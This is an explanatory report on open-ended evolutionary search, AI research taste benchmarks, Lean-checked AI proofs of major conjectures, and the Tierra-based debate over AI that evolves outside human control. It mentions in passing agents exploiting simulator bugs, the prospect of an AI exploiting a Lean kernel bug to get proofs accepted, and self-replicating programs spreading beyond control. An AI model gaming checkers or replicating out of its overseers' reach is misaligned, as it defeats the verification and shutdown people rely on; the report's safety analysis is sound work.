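The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own code, but people chose the tests used to score them. A system that also made up its own problems could keep going after it had solved every problem people thought to set. It might then work on problems that people can't understand. Researchers call a search open-ended if it keeps producing new problems or artifacts and has no fixed final goal.

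### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated robots that cross them. Each robot has two legs, with motors at the hips and knees. A small neural network takes in 24 measurements, such as the distance to the ground ahead, and controls the four motors. A short list of numbers sets the height of a course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground.

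A walker gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

A run starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. In every round, POET trains each walker a little on its own course, using an evolution strategy with 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network. At intervals it also creates new courses:

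1. A course can have offspring once its walker scores at least 200 on it.
2. POET makes 512 copies of such courses and changes some of their numbers at random. A change might widen the largest gap by 0.4 units, for example.
3. Each new course receives a copy of its parent's walker. POET keeps the course only if this walker scores between 50 and 300. Below that range the course is too hard to learn from, and above it the course is too easy.
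4. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
5. Starting with the most novel course, it tries out the walkers from all the other courses and gives the new course the best one. If the score is still between 50 and 300, the course joins the population. POET stops when it has admitted its quota.

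The population holds 20 courses, and new ones replace the oldest. The lower limit of 50 guards against disengagement, which can occur when evolving tests such as Hillis's become too hard for every candidate.

POET also regularly tries every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a walker from another course does better than the course's current walker, a copy of it replaces the current one. In three runs, about half of these comparisons led to a replacement.

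In one case, copying a walker between courses helped POET find a better gait. On flat ground, the walker learned to shuffle along in a crouch. In round 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until, after several hundred more rounds, it learned to stand up and jump. In round 1,175, POET copied it back to the flat course, where it developed a faster, upright gait and scored 349. The original crouching walker, given the same amount of training on flat ground alone, reached 309 and never stood up.

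### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one. They used the same training method and made five attempts per course, each of up to 16,000 steps.

| Course | Best score from direct training | POET's walker |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | over 230 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 | over 230 |
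| High stumps | 13.6 | over 230 |
| Very large steps | 24.0 | over 230 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 | over 230 |

The directly trained walkers moved forward and then stopped in front of an obstacle. They lost no points by standing still, but a failed jump lost them 100. A walker learning to jump would have had to score worse for a while, and selection for the score prevented that.

A gradual curriculum started with flat ground and raised the obstacles one step towards a target course each time the walker scored 200. Given as much training as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors, it often solved the easiest of three groups of courses but fell well short on the two harder groups. Without transfers, POET itself never solved a course in the hardest group, so its advantage came largely from keeping many courses going at once and moving skills between them. A person planning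 a curriculum would be unlikely to guess that a walker needs stumps to learn to walk well on flat ground.

The comparison favours POET because the researchers picked the targets from courses it had already solved. Anyone who needs a walker for one particular course can't direct POET towards that course, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET may never reach it.

POET's problems also came from a narrow range. People had listed the kinds of obstacle, set a maximum for each, and written the scoring rule and the admission limits. A run could widen a gap, but it could not add a new kind of obstacle, such as a river to swim across. Anyone can understand one of POET's problems by looking at the course, even though nobody chose the problems one by one.

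### Searching without a goal

Two of POET's developers, Lehman and Stanley, had already argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. They compare some problems to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. A search whose fitness function rewards greater distance between the fingers will never find the way out. They call such functions deceptive, and expect more deception as goals become more ambitious, because people then know less about the steps that lead there.

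Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. They tested it on a simulated robot in mazes. A neural network steers the robot for a fixed time, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest walls and four that indicate the direction of the goal. The obvious fitness function, how close the robot ends up to the goal, can mislead the search because the mazes have dead ends that lead near the goal. A robot in one of them can find the real route only by first moving further away.

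Novelty search records where each robot finishes, and gives it this score:

ρ(x) = 1/k × [dist(x, μ<sub>1</sub>) + dist(x, μ<sub>2</sub>) + … + dist(x, μ<sub>k</sub>)]

Here x is the robot's finishing point, and μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub> are the k nearest finishing points of other robots, in the present population or in an archive of earlier robots that were novel at the time. Suppose k is 3. Robot A stops in a dead end 10 units from the goal, where three earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away from it, so its novelty is 2. Robot B stops in a remote corner 90 units from the goal, and the three nearest finishing points are 20, 25 and 30 units away, so its novelty is 25. Novelty search therefore ranks B above A, the reverse of the ordinary fitness function's ranking. As more robots finish in the dead end, the novelty of finishing there falls, and the search spreads to the rest of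 the maze. The program checks whether each robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

Novelty search found the goal in significantly fewer trials than the search that rewarded closeness to it. In harder mazes, rewarding closeness almost always failed, while novelty search nearly always succeeded. Novelty search also evolved two-legged walkers that went further than walkers selected for distance. Sims's toppling creatures suggest why. A score for distance or speed favours whichever body falls furthest, but novelty search soon stops rewarding the usual ways of falling, so a walker has to stay upright to do something new.

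Lehman and Stanley argue that this differs from trying everything, because a huge number of different networks steer the robot to the same spot, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than networks. Their method also starts with small networks and gradually adds connections, so it tends to try simple behaviours before complicated ones. They don't claim that it suits every problem. It suits those where the obvious fitness function misleads and people can easily say what counts as a different behaviour.

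### Who decides what is interesting

That last condition depends on human judgment, because someone has to choose what "dist" measures. Lehman and Stanley say that the choice must fit the problem. In the maze, they compared only the robots' finishing points, which helped because the goal was a place and the search spread across places. If they had compared the number of turns each robot made, the search might have kept collecting new ways of turning around near the start.

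Every open-ended system needs such a filter, because it could always make more new things than anyone could want. In nature, the filter is survival and reproduction. In POET, it is the range from 50 to 300 and the distance between lists of numbers. A filter is harder to write for a broader field. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins could end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins.

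They suggest using language models as the filter, since these have learned from human writing what people find interesting. The filter would still come from people, but nobody would have written down its criteria, and it would inherit human blind spots. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, recall that for many years AI researchers could not tell how much potential deep neural networks had. A filter trained on what researchers wrote in those years might have discarded deep neural networks.

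### A definition with an observer in it

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, build the filter into a definition of open-endedness. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one artifact after another and tries to predict the later ones. The artifacts could be designs, programs or theorems. The observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts is ℓ(t, T), and E stands for the average over chance. The system is novel if:

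for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that, whatever the observer has seen so far, there is always a harder artifact to predict further ahead. The system is learnable if:

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, seeing more artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. These invented errors fit the pattern:

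| Artifacts seen so far | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Novelty means that the errors rise along each row, and learnability means that they fall down each column. A television showing random noise fails the test for novelty, because once the observer has learned what the noise is like on average, nothing more surprising appears. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the test for learnability, because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one. The choice of error measure reflects what the observer finds interesting. A research student reading a laboratory's papers, for example, will try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts.

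POET passes the test for a while. Random changes to its courses produce surprises, and because each change is small, a course's ancestors are a good guide to it. But the surprises will end once the walkers can cross every course the system can represent. Google DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, gained new abilities for about a month before levelling off.

### What biology has that artificial evolution lacks

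Evolution on Earth has not levelled off in billions of years. In *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (2021), Miikkulainen and Forrest point to three differences between biological and computational evolution that may help explain this.

Evolutionary algorithms usually have small populations and strong selection, so they quickly remove neutral or slightly harmful changes, even though later improvements can build on them. Many such changes survive in large natural populations under weaker selection. Software could tolerate many of them too, since up to 30–40% of random changes to source code have no effect on the functions that tests check.

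The algorithms also tend to encode a solution directly, so that one number in the string sets one part of the design. In living things, genes act through long chains of interaction with each other, neighbouring cells and the environment, so a genome doesn't have to contain all the information needed to build the organism.

Finally, artificial evolution had produced nothing like the major transitions in biology, such as the step from single cells to multicellular bodies. As an example of a possible transition, Miikkulainen and Forrest describe a population of simulated agents that discovers how to build roads and vehicles, after which evolution could work on everything that fast travel makes possible. People can engineer transitions by hand, for instance by packaging an evolved skill as a component for the next run. More computing power could allow larger populations, but nobody knows how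 to make transitions happen without engineering them by hand, because biologists can describe natural transitions but can't yet explain the mechanism.

These limits applied to systems built by 2021, most of which varied their candidates at random. They are a reason to doubt that POET or similar systems would exceed human understanding just by running for longer.

### When the observer falls behind

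The definition also covers the possibility that a system could become too advanced for people to learn from. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind's Go programs, which kept finding strategies during training that surprised experts. Experts could improve their own play by studying these strategies, but an average player can't. At some point in the training, the moves become so strange that seeing more of them teaches the average player nothing, and the system is no longer learnable for that player.

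If this happened to every human observer, the system would stop being open-ended for people, even though it kept producing artifacts. It might remain open-ended for itself, since the definition allows a system to be its own observer, and a machine can have a far better memory than a person. Hughes and colleagues therefore want human observers to take priority where safety is concerned. They argue that a system is hard to oversee, and not much use to people, if people can't understand what it produces.

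A single artifact can be useful even if nobody understands how it works. People use wireless chips whose layouts nobody can explain, because engineers knew what the chips had to do and could measure whether they did it. But people had set that problem. If the machine also chose the problem and people couldn't understand it, they wouldn't know what to measure or why a good result would matter.

The definition also measures only prediction, so an observer who can predict a system's next artifact may still be unable to explain any of its artifacts.

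A system that has surpassed people may not be better than them at everything. Other researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, one of these Go programs, and some of those strategies are simple enough for amateurs to learn. An open-ended search can produce a system with gaps in its knowledge that no person would have.

### Creativity against control

Open-ended searches are hard to oversee even while people can still follow what they produce, because the experimenter influences the products only indirectly, more like someone regulating an economy than someone designing a product. Ecoffet and colleagues compare what the experimenter wants, what the system rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In an ordinary search, the reward directly translates what the experimenter wants, though it may have loopholes. In an open-ended search, the reward is more like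 a guess about which conditions might eventually lead to something good.

Natural evolution shows how far the goals a system pursues can differ from what it was selected for. Selection favored people who pursued food and sex because doing so led to reproduction, but people later invented birth control. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

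Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard all such drift as bad. If a designer had kept humans strictly to evolution's reward, having as many descendants as possible, much of what people value would have been lost, including justice, love and intellectual curiosity. The argument is attractive, but it rests on the agents' view of the outcome. People who build an open-ended system would be in evolution's position, and the agents' new aims might serve the builders' purposes as poorly as birth control serves reproduction.

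The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. These cases fit the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, since the fox breeders chose the parents in every generation, while the bees and toads bred without human control.

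Ecoffet and colleagues mostly propose experiments and make few confident recommendations. Researchers could stop an open-ended run, restart several copies of it with different random choices, and see how far the copies diverge. If the copies ended up in similar places, people could predict at least the broad outcome. Another test would be to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Avoiding crashes during the search is much harder than discarding them afterwards, but it matters when a single trial could do harm.

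People could also select the candidates themselves, but this takes too much of their time, so Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to do most of the selecting. Hughes and colleagues add that a system could be tasked with teaching its observers, or at least with pointing out unexpected and important artifacts. They also hope that AI will help explain what other AI systems produce as fast as those systems produce it.

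Any of these safeguards could go out of date. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) warns that guidance suited to an early stage of a search may stop working later, so people would have to keep revising it. For example, a preference model learns from people's opinions about artifacts they have seen, but an open-ended system is supposed to produce artifacts they haven't seen.

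### How well AI chose research questions in 2026

Language models can now propose research projects and carry them out, so they could choose from a far wider range of problems than obstacle courses. Their measured skill at choosing depends on which part of the choice researchers test. *Tastybench* separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it.

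On tactics, the best models have outperformed experts in at least one test. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At 2.3 times the efficiency, it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score.

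The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The newer models reached a given level of quality much sooner, but the quality of their final results showed no similar acceleration.

Models do much worse at judging which project deserves attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' preferences with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgments they were highly confident in. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, much of the model's lead over guessing could be luck.

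The weak result on *TASTE* seems to contradict *TasteVal*, where a model beat experts by designing a series of experiments and learning from each result. The most likely explanation is that *TasteVal* supplied the problem and a score, so the model could tell whether an experiment had helped. In *TASTE*, the models had to judge proposals without any results to learn from. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers similarly distinguishes research with easily verified results from research without them. Models may therefore need an evaluator to choose experiments well, just as evolutionary algorithms need one to succeed.

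Neither *TASTE* nor *IdeaTaste* could give a high score to a good question that people had not thought of. *TASTE* measures agreement with human researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would have led to more. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used published research instead of opinions. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. A brilliant proposal that nobody else pursued that year would therefore have scored badly. The models came close to the human researchers in their broad directions but were far behind in their concrete approaches.

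The proposals in *IdeaTaste* followed the broad directions of human research, so the worry that models will ask questions people can't follow does not fit these models very well. People had more trouble keeping up with the models' answers to questions that people had asked, especially in mathematics.

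## Machine-made proofs and how far people follow them

The AI systems behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 are trained language models, not evolutionary algorithms. This report includes them because they are the strongest current test of whether machine results exceed human understanding. A circuit is useful if it works, but mathematicians also want a proof to show why a theorem is true. A computer can verify that a proof is correct, so any remaining doubt is about how well people understand it.

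### What Lean guarantees

Many of these proofs are written as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians ordinarily leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a Lean proof can't leave out anything. It can, however, cite theorems from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 that Lean has already checked.

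A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. This requires no understanding of the argument, just as a sorting network can be tested on every string of zeros and ones without understanding how it sorts. Long proofs can also be checked quickly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check that proof, which is about 17 million lines of code.

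Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, his version is false, so nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement also required c to be smaller than a, it would be obviously true, and Lean would accept a short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

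The code can also prove something other than what the accompanying paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a similar problem with a result on fluid flow that OpenAI had announced in September. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of that result does not correspond to the written one, so anyone who studies the written proof is following an argument that Lean has not checked.

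Lean's kernel could also have a bug, and an AI system under pressure to produce proofs that Lean accepts might exploit it, as Feldt's evolved controllers exploited an overflow in their simulator. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models helped people find several bugs in Lean and other checkers in 2026, but he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

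### Two conjectures that people could follow

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that compute new coordinates from old ones by adding and multiplying, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever a map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another map of the same kind undoes it.

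By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking such a counterexample only requires computing the Jacobian determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The check doesn't explain why this particular map works. Tao uses "digestion" to mean making sense of a result after someone has found it.

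The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about how much of its input a quantum computer has to read. If it reads only a few bits, a simple polynomial in the input bits gives its chance of answering "yes". Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that any such polynomial is either nearly constant or depends noticeably on at least one bit. If they are right, an ordinary computer can read that bit, fill in its value and repeat the step until the answer is nearly settled. A quantum computer then couldn't answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

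In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it. The experts had a good starting point because computer scientists already knew what the conjecture would imply and how an ordinary computer could use it, so only the proof was new to them.

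### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 50,849,235 primes below a billion, which is 1,701 more than the true number, 50,847,534. The hypothesis implies a limit on the formula's error at every size, and for a billion that limit is about 26,000. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years.

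On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. He published 175,187 files of Lean code and no explanatory paper. Alpöge had guided the work for months, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him admitting that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length is 60,000 pages.

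Volunteers checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the proof and the formal statement. The statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have proved an easier version by mistake.

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's proof, written for human readers, was now in doubt. Nobody had read through the proof that Alpöge released, but it was about to be certified.

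Four days after the release, Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett reports, but number theorists had begun to find out. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It grew from 164 pages in the first version, of 21 November, to 265 the next day. Rubinstein derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two further estimates that he proves from published theorems. He reduces the inequality to thirteen smaller claims in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. Readers can follow the outline but must still rely on Lean for the central part.

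On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the proof. Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

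### The 15,000 pages people already had

Long before 2026, mathematicians relied on a proof too long for any one person to absorb, that of the classification theorem for finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite systems of symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem states that each of them belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The human proof, written by many people over decades, fills about 15,000 pages.

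On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The theorem still held, but human authorship had not guaranteed that the proof was free of errors or that anyone had followed all of it. Each part of the human proof had presumably made sense to the people who wrote it, though, which was an advantage over Alpöge's code.

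People also have to check the definitions in the formal version. Buzzard points out that the statement depends on definitions contained in about 5,600 lines of code, including those of the sporadic groups. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. A definition that let in too many groups could be harder to catch this way, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

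### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating such problems as benchmarks. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because people could rarely do it without new insights, which others then studied, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. A machine can now supply the answer without that process.

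The problem the medallists complain about resembles the earlier cases of specification gaming, such as Sims's creatures that fell over instead of walking. The analogy is inexact because a correct proof is a real achievement and may contain the insights people were looking for. But a company that counts solved problems has no reason to wait for anyone to understand the solutions.

A week before the declaration, Tao (2026), one of its signatories, explained what might be lost, using the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow as his example. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down under these equations. Tao thought the answer would not radically change weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know what their simulations can and can't do. He saw much of the problem's value in the methods people would develop to solve it, and feared that a mostly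 machine-made solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

The medallists also objected to rushed announcements. Computational Complexity (2026) describes researchers using Lean as a time-stamp, which lets them claim a theorem before producing an explainable write-up. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. The accompanying paper was written using Claude and is nearly 100 pages long. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid calling it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed.

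More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but others disputed it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replies that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He sees a machine's verified theorems as additions to the tools available, and compares using them to using satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without any expertise. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers understand how satellite navigation works even if its users don't, whereas in November nobody had that understanding of the Riemann proof.

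M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they should also have criticised their own institutions. Universities count papers and journals compete for results, so mathematicians were rewarding output long before AI companies did. His criticism doesn't refute the declaration, but it suggests a remedy that mathematicians control, which is to give more credit for explaining results.

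Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, also declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the next row was constant (6, 6). He never found a proof but learned a lot from the attempt. He didn't know that Euler had solved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So a solved problem can still teach a student working on it unaided. It is less clear that experts would spend years on a problem a machine has already solved.

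After the Riemann proof appeared, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede went further than the medallists. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they define a proof as something people can share and understand, and conclude that machine-made ones don't qualify. Their definition captures what mathematicians lack, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain. Anyone can now use the Riemann hypothesis in other work without assuming it.

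### What makes a proof hard to absorb

The length of the code is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand:

| Computer-checked proof | Lines at first | Lines after shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (about 20 work-years by people) | 500,000 | – |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (AI) | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (AI) | 13 million | – |
| Riemann hypothesis (AI) | 17 million | 76,000 |

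The code for Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly as long as the original Riemann code, but it "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity. Mathematicians had only the code for the Riemann hypothesis, but they already had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written for people, so they didn't need to get the ideas out of its code.

People can also follow a proof more easily when its strategy is familiar. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results, announced on 20 November, by how well "digested" they were. Alpöge worked on all three, with heavy use of AI. The best digested is a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. It had been written up for human readers. The second is a similar result for the Navier-Stokes equations. Its text still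 needs a proper rewrite, but experts can see the general strategy because they had expected it. A computer finds an approximate solution, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact one lies nearby. The Riemann proof is the least digested. On a first look, it seemed to draw on so much of modern number theory that even specialists would probably have to learn material from outside their own field.

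People do most of the work of understanding such results, increasingly with the help of AI. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes the first paper about the construction in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result from September, by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol. It reports that they used AI to decipher the machine's paper and checked the resulting statements against the Lean code, but expressly did not claim to have verified the construction themselves. The essay also reports that Gowers and the mathematician Scott Armstrong expect understanding to come after the proof instead of before it, in this case within weeks.

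*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises Tao's view that AI is already strong at generating proofs and is quickly getting better at verifying them, but that explaining, publishing and "canonicalizing" them still takes sustained human involvement. Canonicalizing a result means finding its natural general form and its best proof, and connecting it with the rest of mathematics. The compact Riemann proof, which arrived within five days, suggests that AI can take over some of the tidying, but a shorter Lean proof still doesn't teach anyone the argument. Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that authors and their tools can't complete this process by themselves, because other mathematicians have to agree on what matters in a result and make it part of their own work. AI companies also have an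 interest in this process, since their models learned mathematics from theories that people had reworked this way.

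## Tierra and the dispute over AI that evolves outside human control

Tom Ray, the biologist whose evolving programs Kelly described in *Out of Control*, built Tierra around 1990. It was a world inside a computer where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Unlike the AI systems that proved theorems in 2026, which worked on questions people had asked, Ray's programs had no assigned task, and nobody decided which ones did well. Researchers now cite Tierra in a dispute about whether AI could start to evolve in the same way, outside human control.

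### Eighty instructions and no fitness function

Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that selection by human-written criteria can never be as creative as natural selection. He wanted programs that copied themselves, because those that left the most copies would become the most common without anyone having to define success.

He wrote the first program, or "creature", by hand. Its 80 instructions only copied the program into another part of memory. He put it in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup. Each creature had its own simulated processor, and the computer ran these processors in turn, each for a short time. When the soup was nearly full, the system deleted creatures, generally starting with the oldest. Random errors made the creatures differ from one another.

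Random changes would nearly always break real machine code, so Ray invented a language of 32 instructions, none of which contains a number such as a memory address. To jump to another piece of code, a creature gives a short pattern, and the system searches in both directions for the nearest pattern that fits it. The jump still works after a mutation changes the program's length.

Jumping by pattern also made parasites possible. No creature could overwrite another's code, but when the nearest fitting pattern lay inside a neighbour, the creature ran the neighbour's instructions. A creature that had lost its copying instructions could therefore still reproduce by running those of a nearby creature.

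| Creature | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Ray's original | 80 |
| A parasite with no copying instructions | 45 |
| The smallest | 22 |
| The largest | over 23,000 |

The smallest creature reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. The original was less than four times as long, so the smaller creature's copying must also have become more efficient. The largest creatures soon died out.

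*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that shorter programs evolved first, then parasites, and then resistant hosts and "hyper-parasites", which stole processor time from the parasites. Later creatures could reproduce only in cooperative groups, and cheats then evolved that exploited the groups. Ray told the Messenger that this variety had surprised him.

He could inspect any creature and trace its ancestry without disturbing the run, so he was well placed to understand what had evolved. He had no control over what evolved next, but he could stop the run at any time.

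Ray could be sure of stopping Tierra because its creatures ran only on a simulated computer. To the real computer they were data, and he considered them no more dangerous than a text file. He thought programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses or worms that are hard to eradicate because they keep changing, though he added that such code might be too fragile to evolve much. Fragility offers less protection now, because language models can rewrite ordinary code without breaking it, as they do in AlphaEvolve.

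### The warning from evolutionary biology

The paper *Evolvable AI*, which distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, who helped to develop the theory of major transitions in evolution. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve.

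Evolution requires that things are copied, that the copies differ, and that they pass on differences affecting how many further copies are made. AI models already loosely meet these conditions, because developers copy and modify them, and people reuse the versions that work well. Müller and colleagues consider this kind of breeding less likely to end in catastrophe than an ecosystem, where versions spread through their own ability to replicate. They use Tierra as part of their evidence that such ecosystems lead to cheating and parasitism, even among very simple programs.

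Müller and colleagues think that evolvable AI could become dangerous before any AI matches human intelligence, because organisms can do harm without intelligence or intent. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts the paper's example of early photosynthetic bacteria, which changed the atmosphere and unintentionally made much of the planet hostile to older forms of life.

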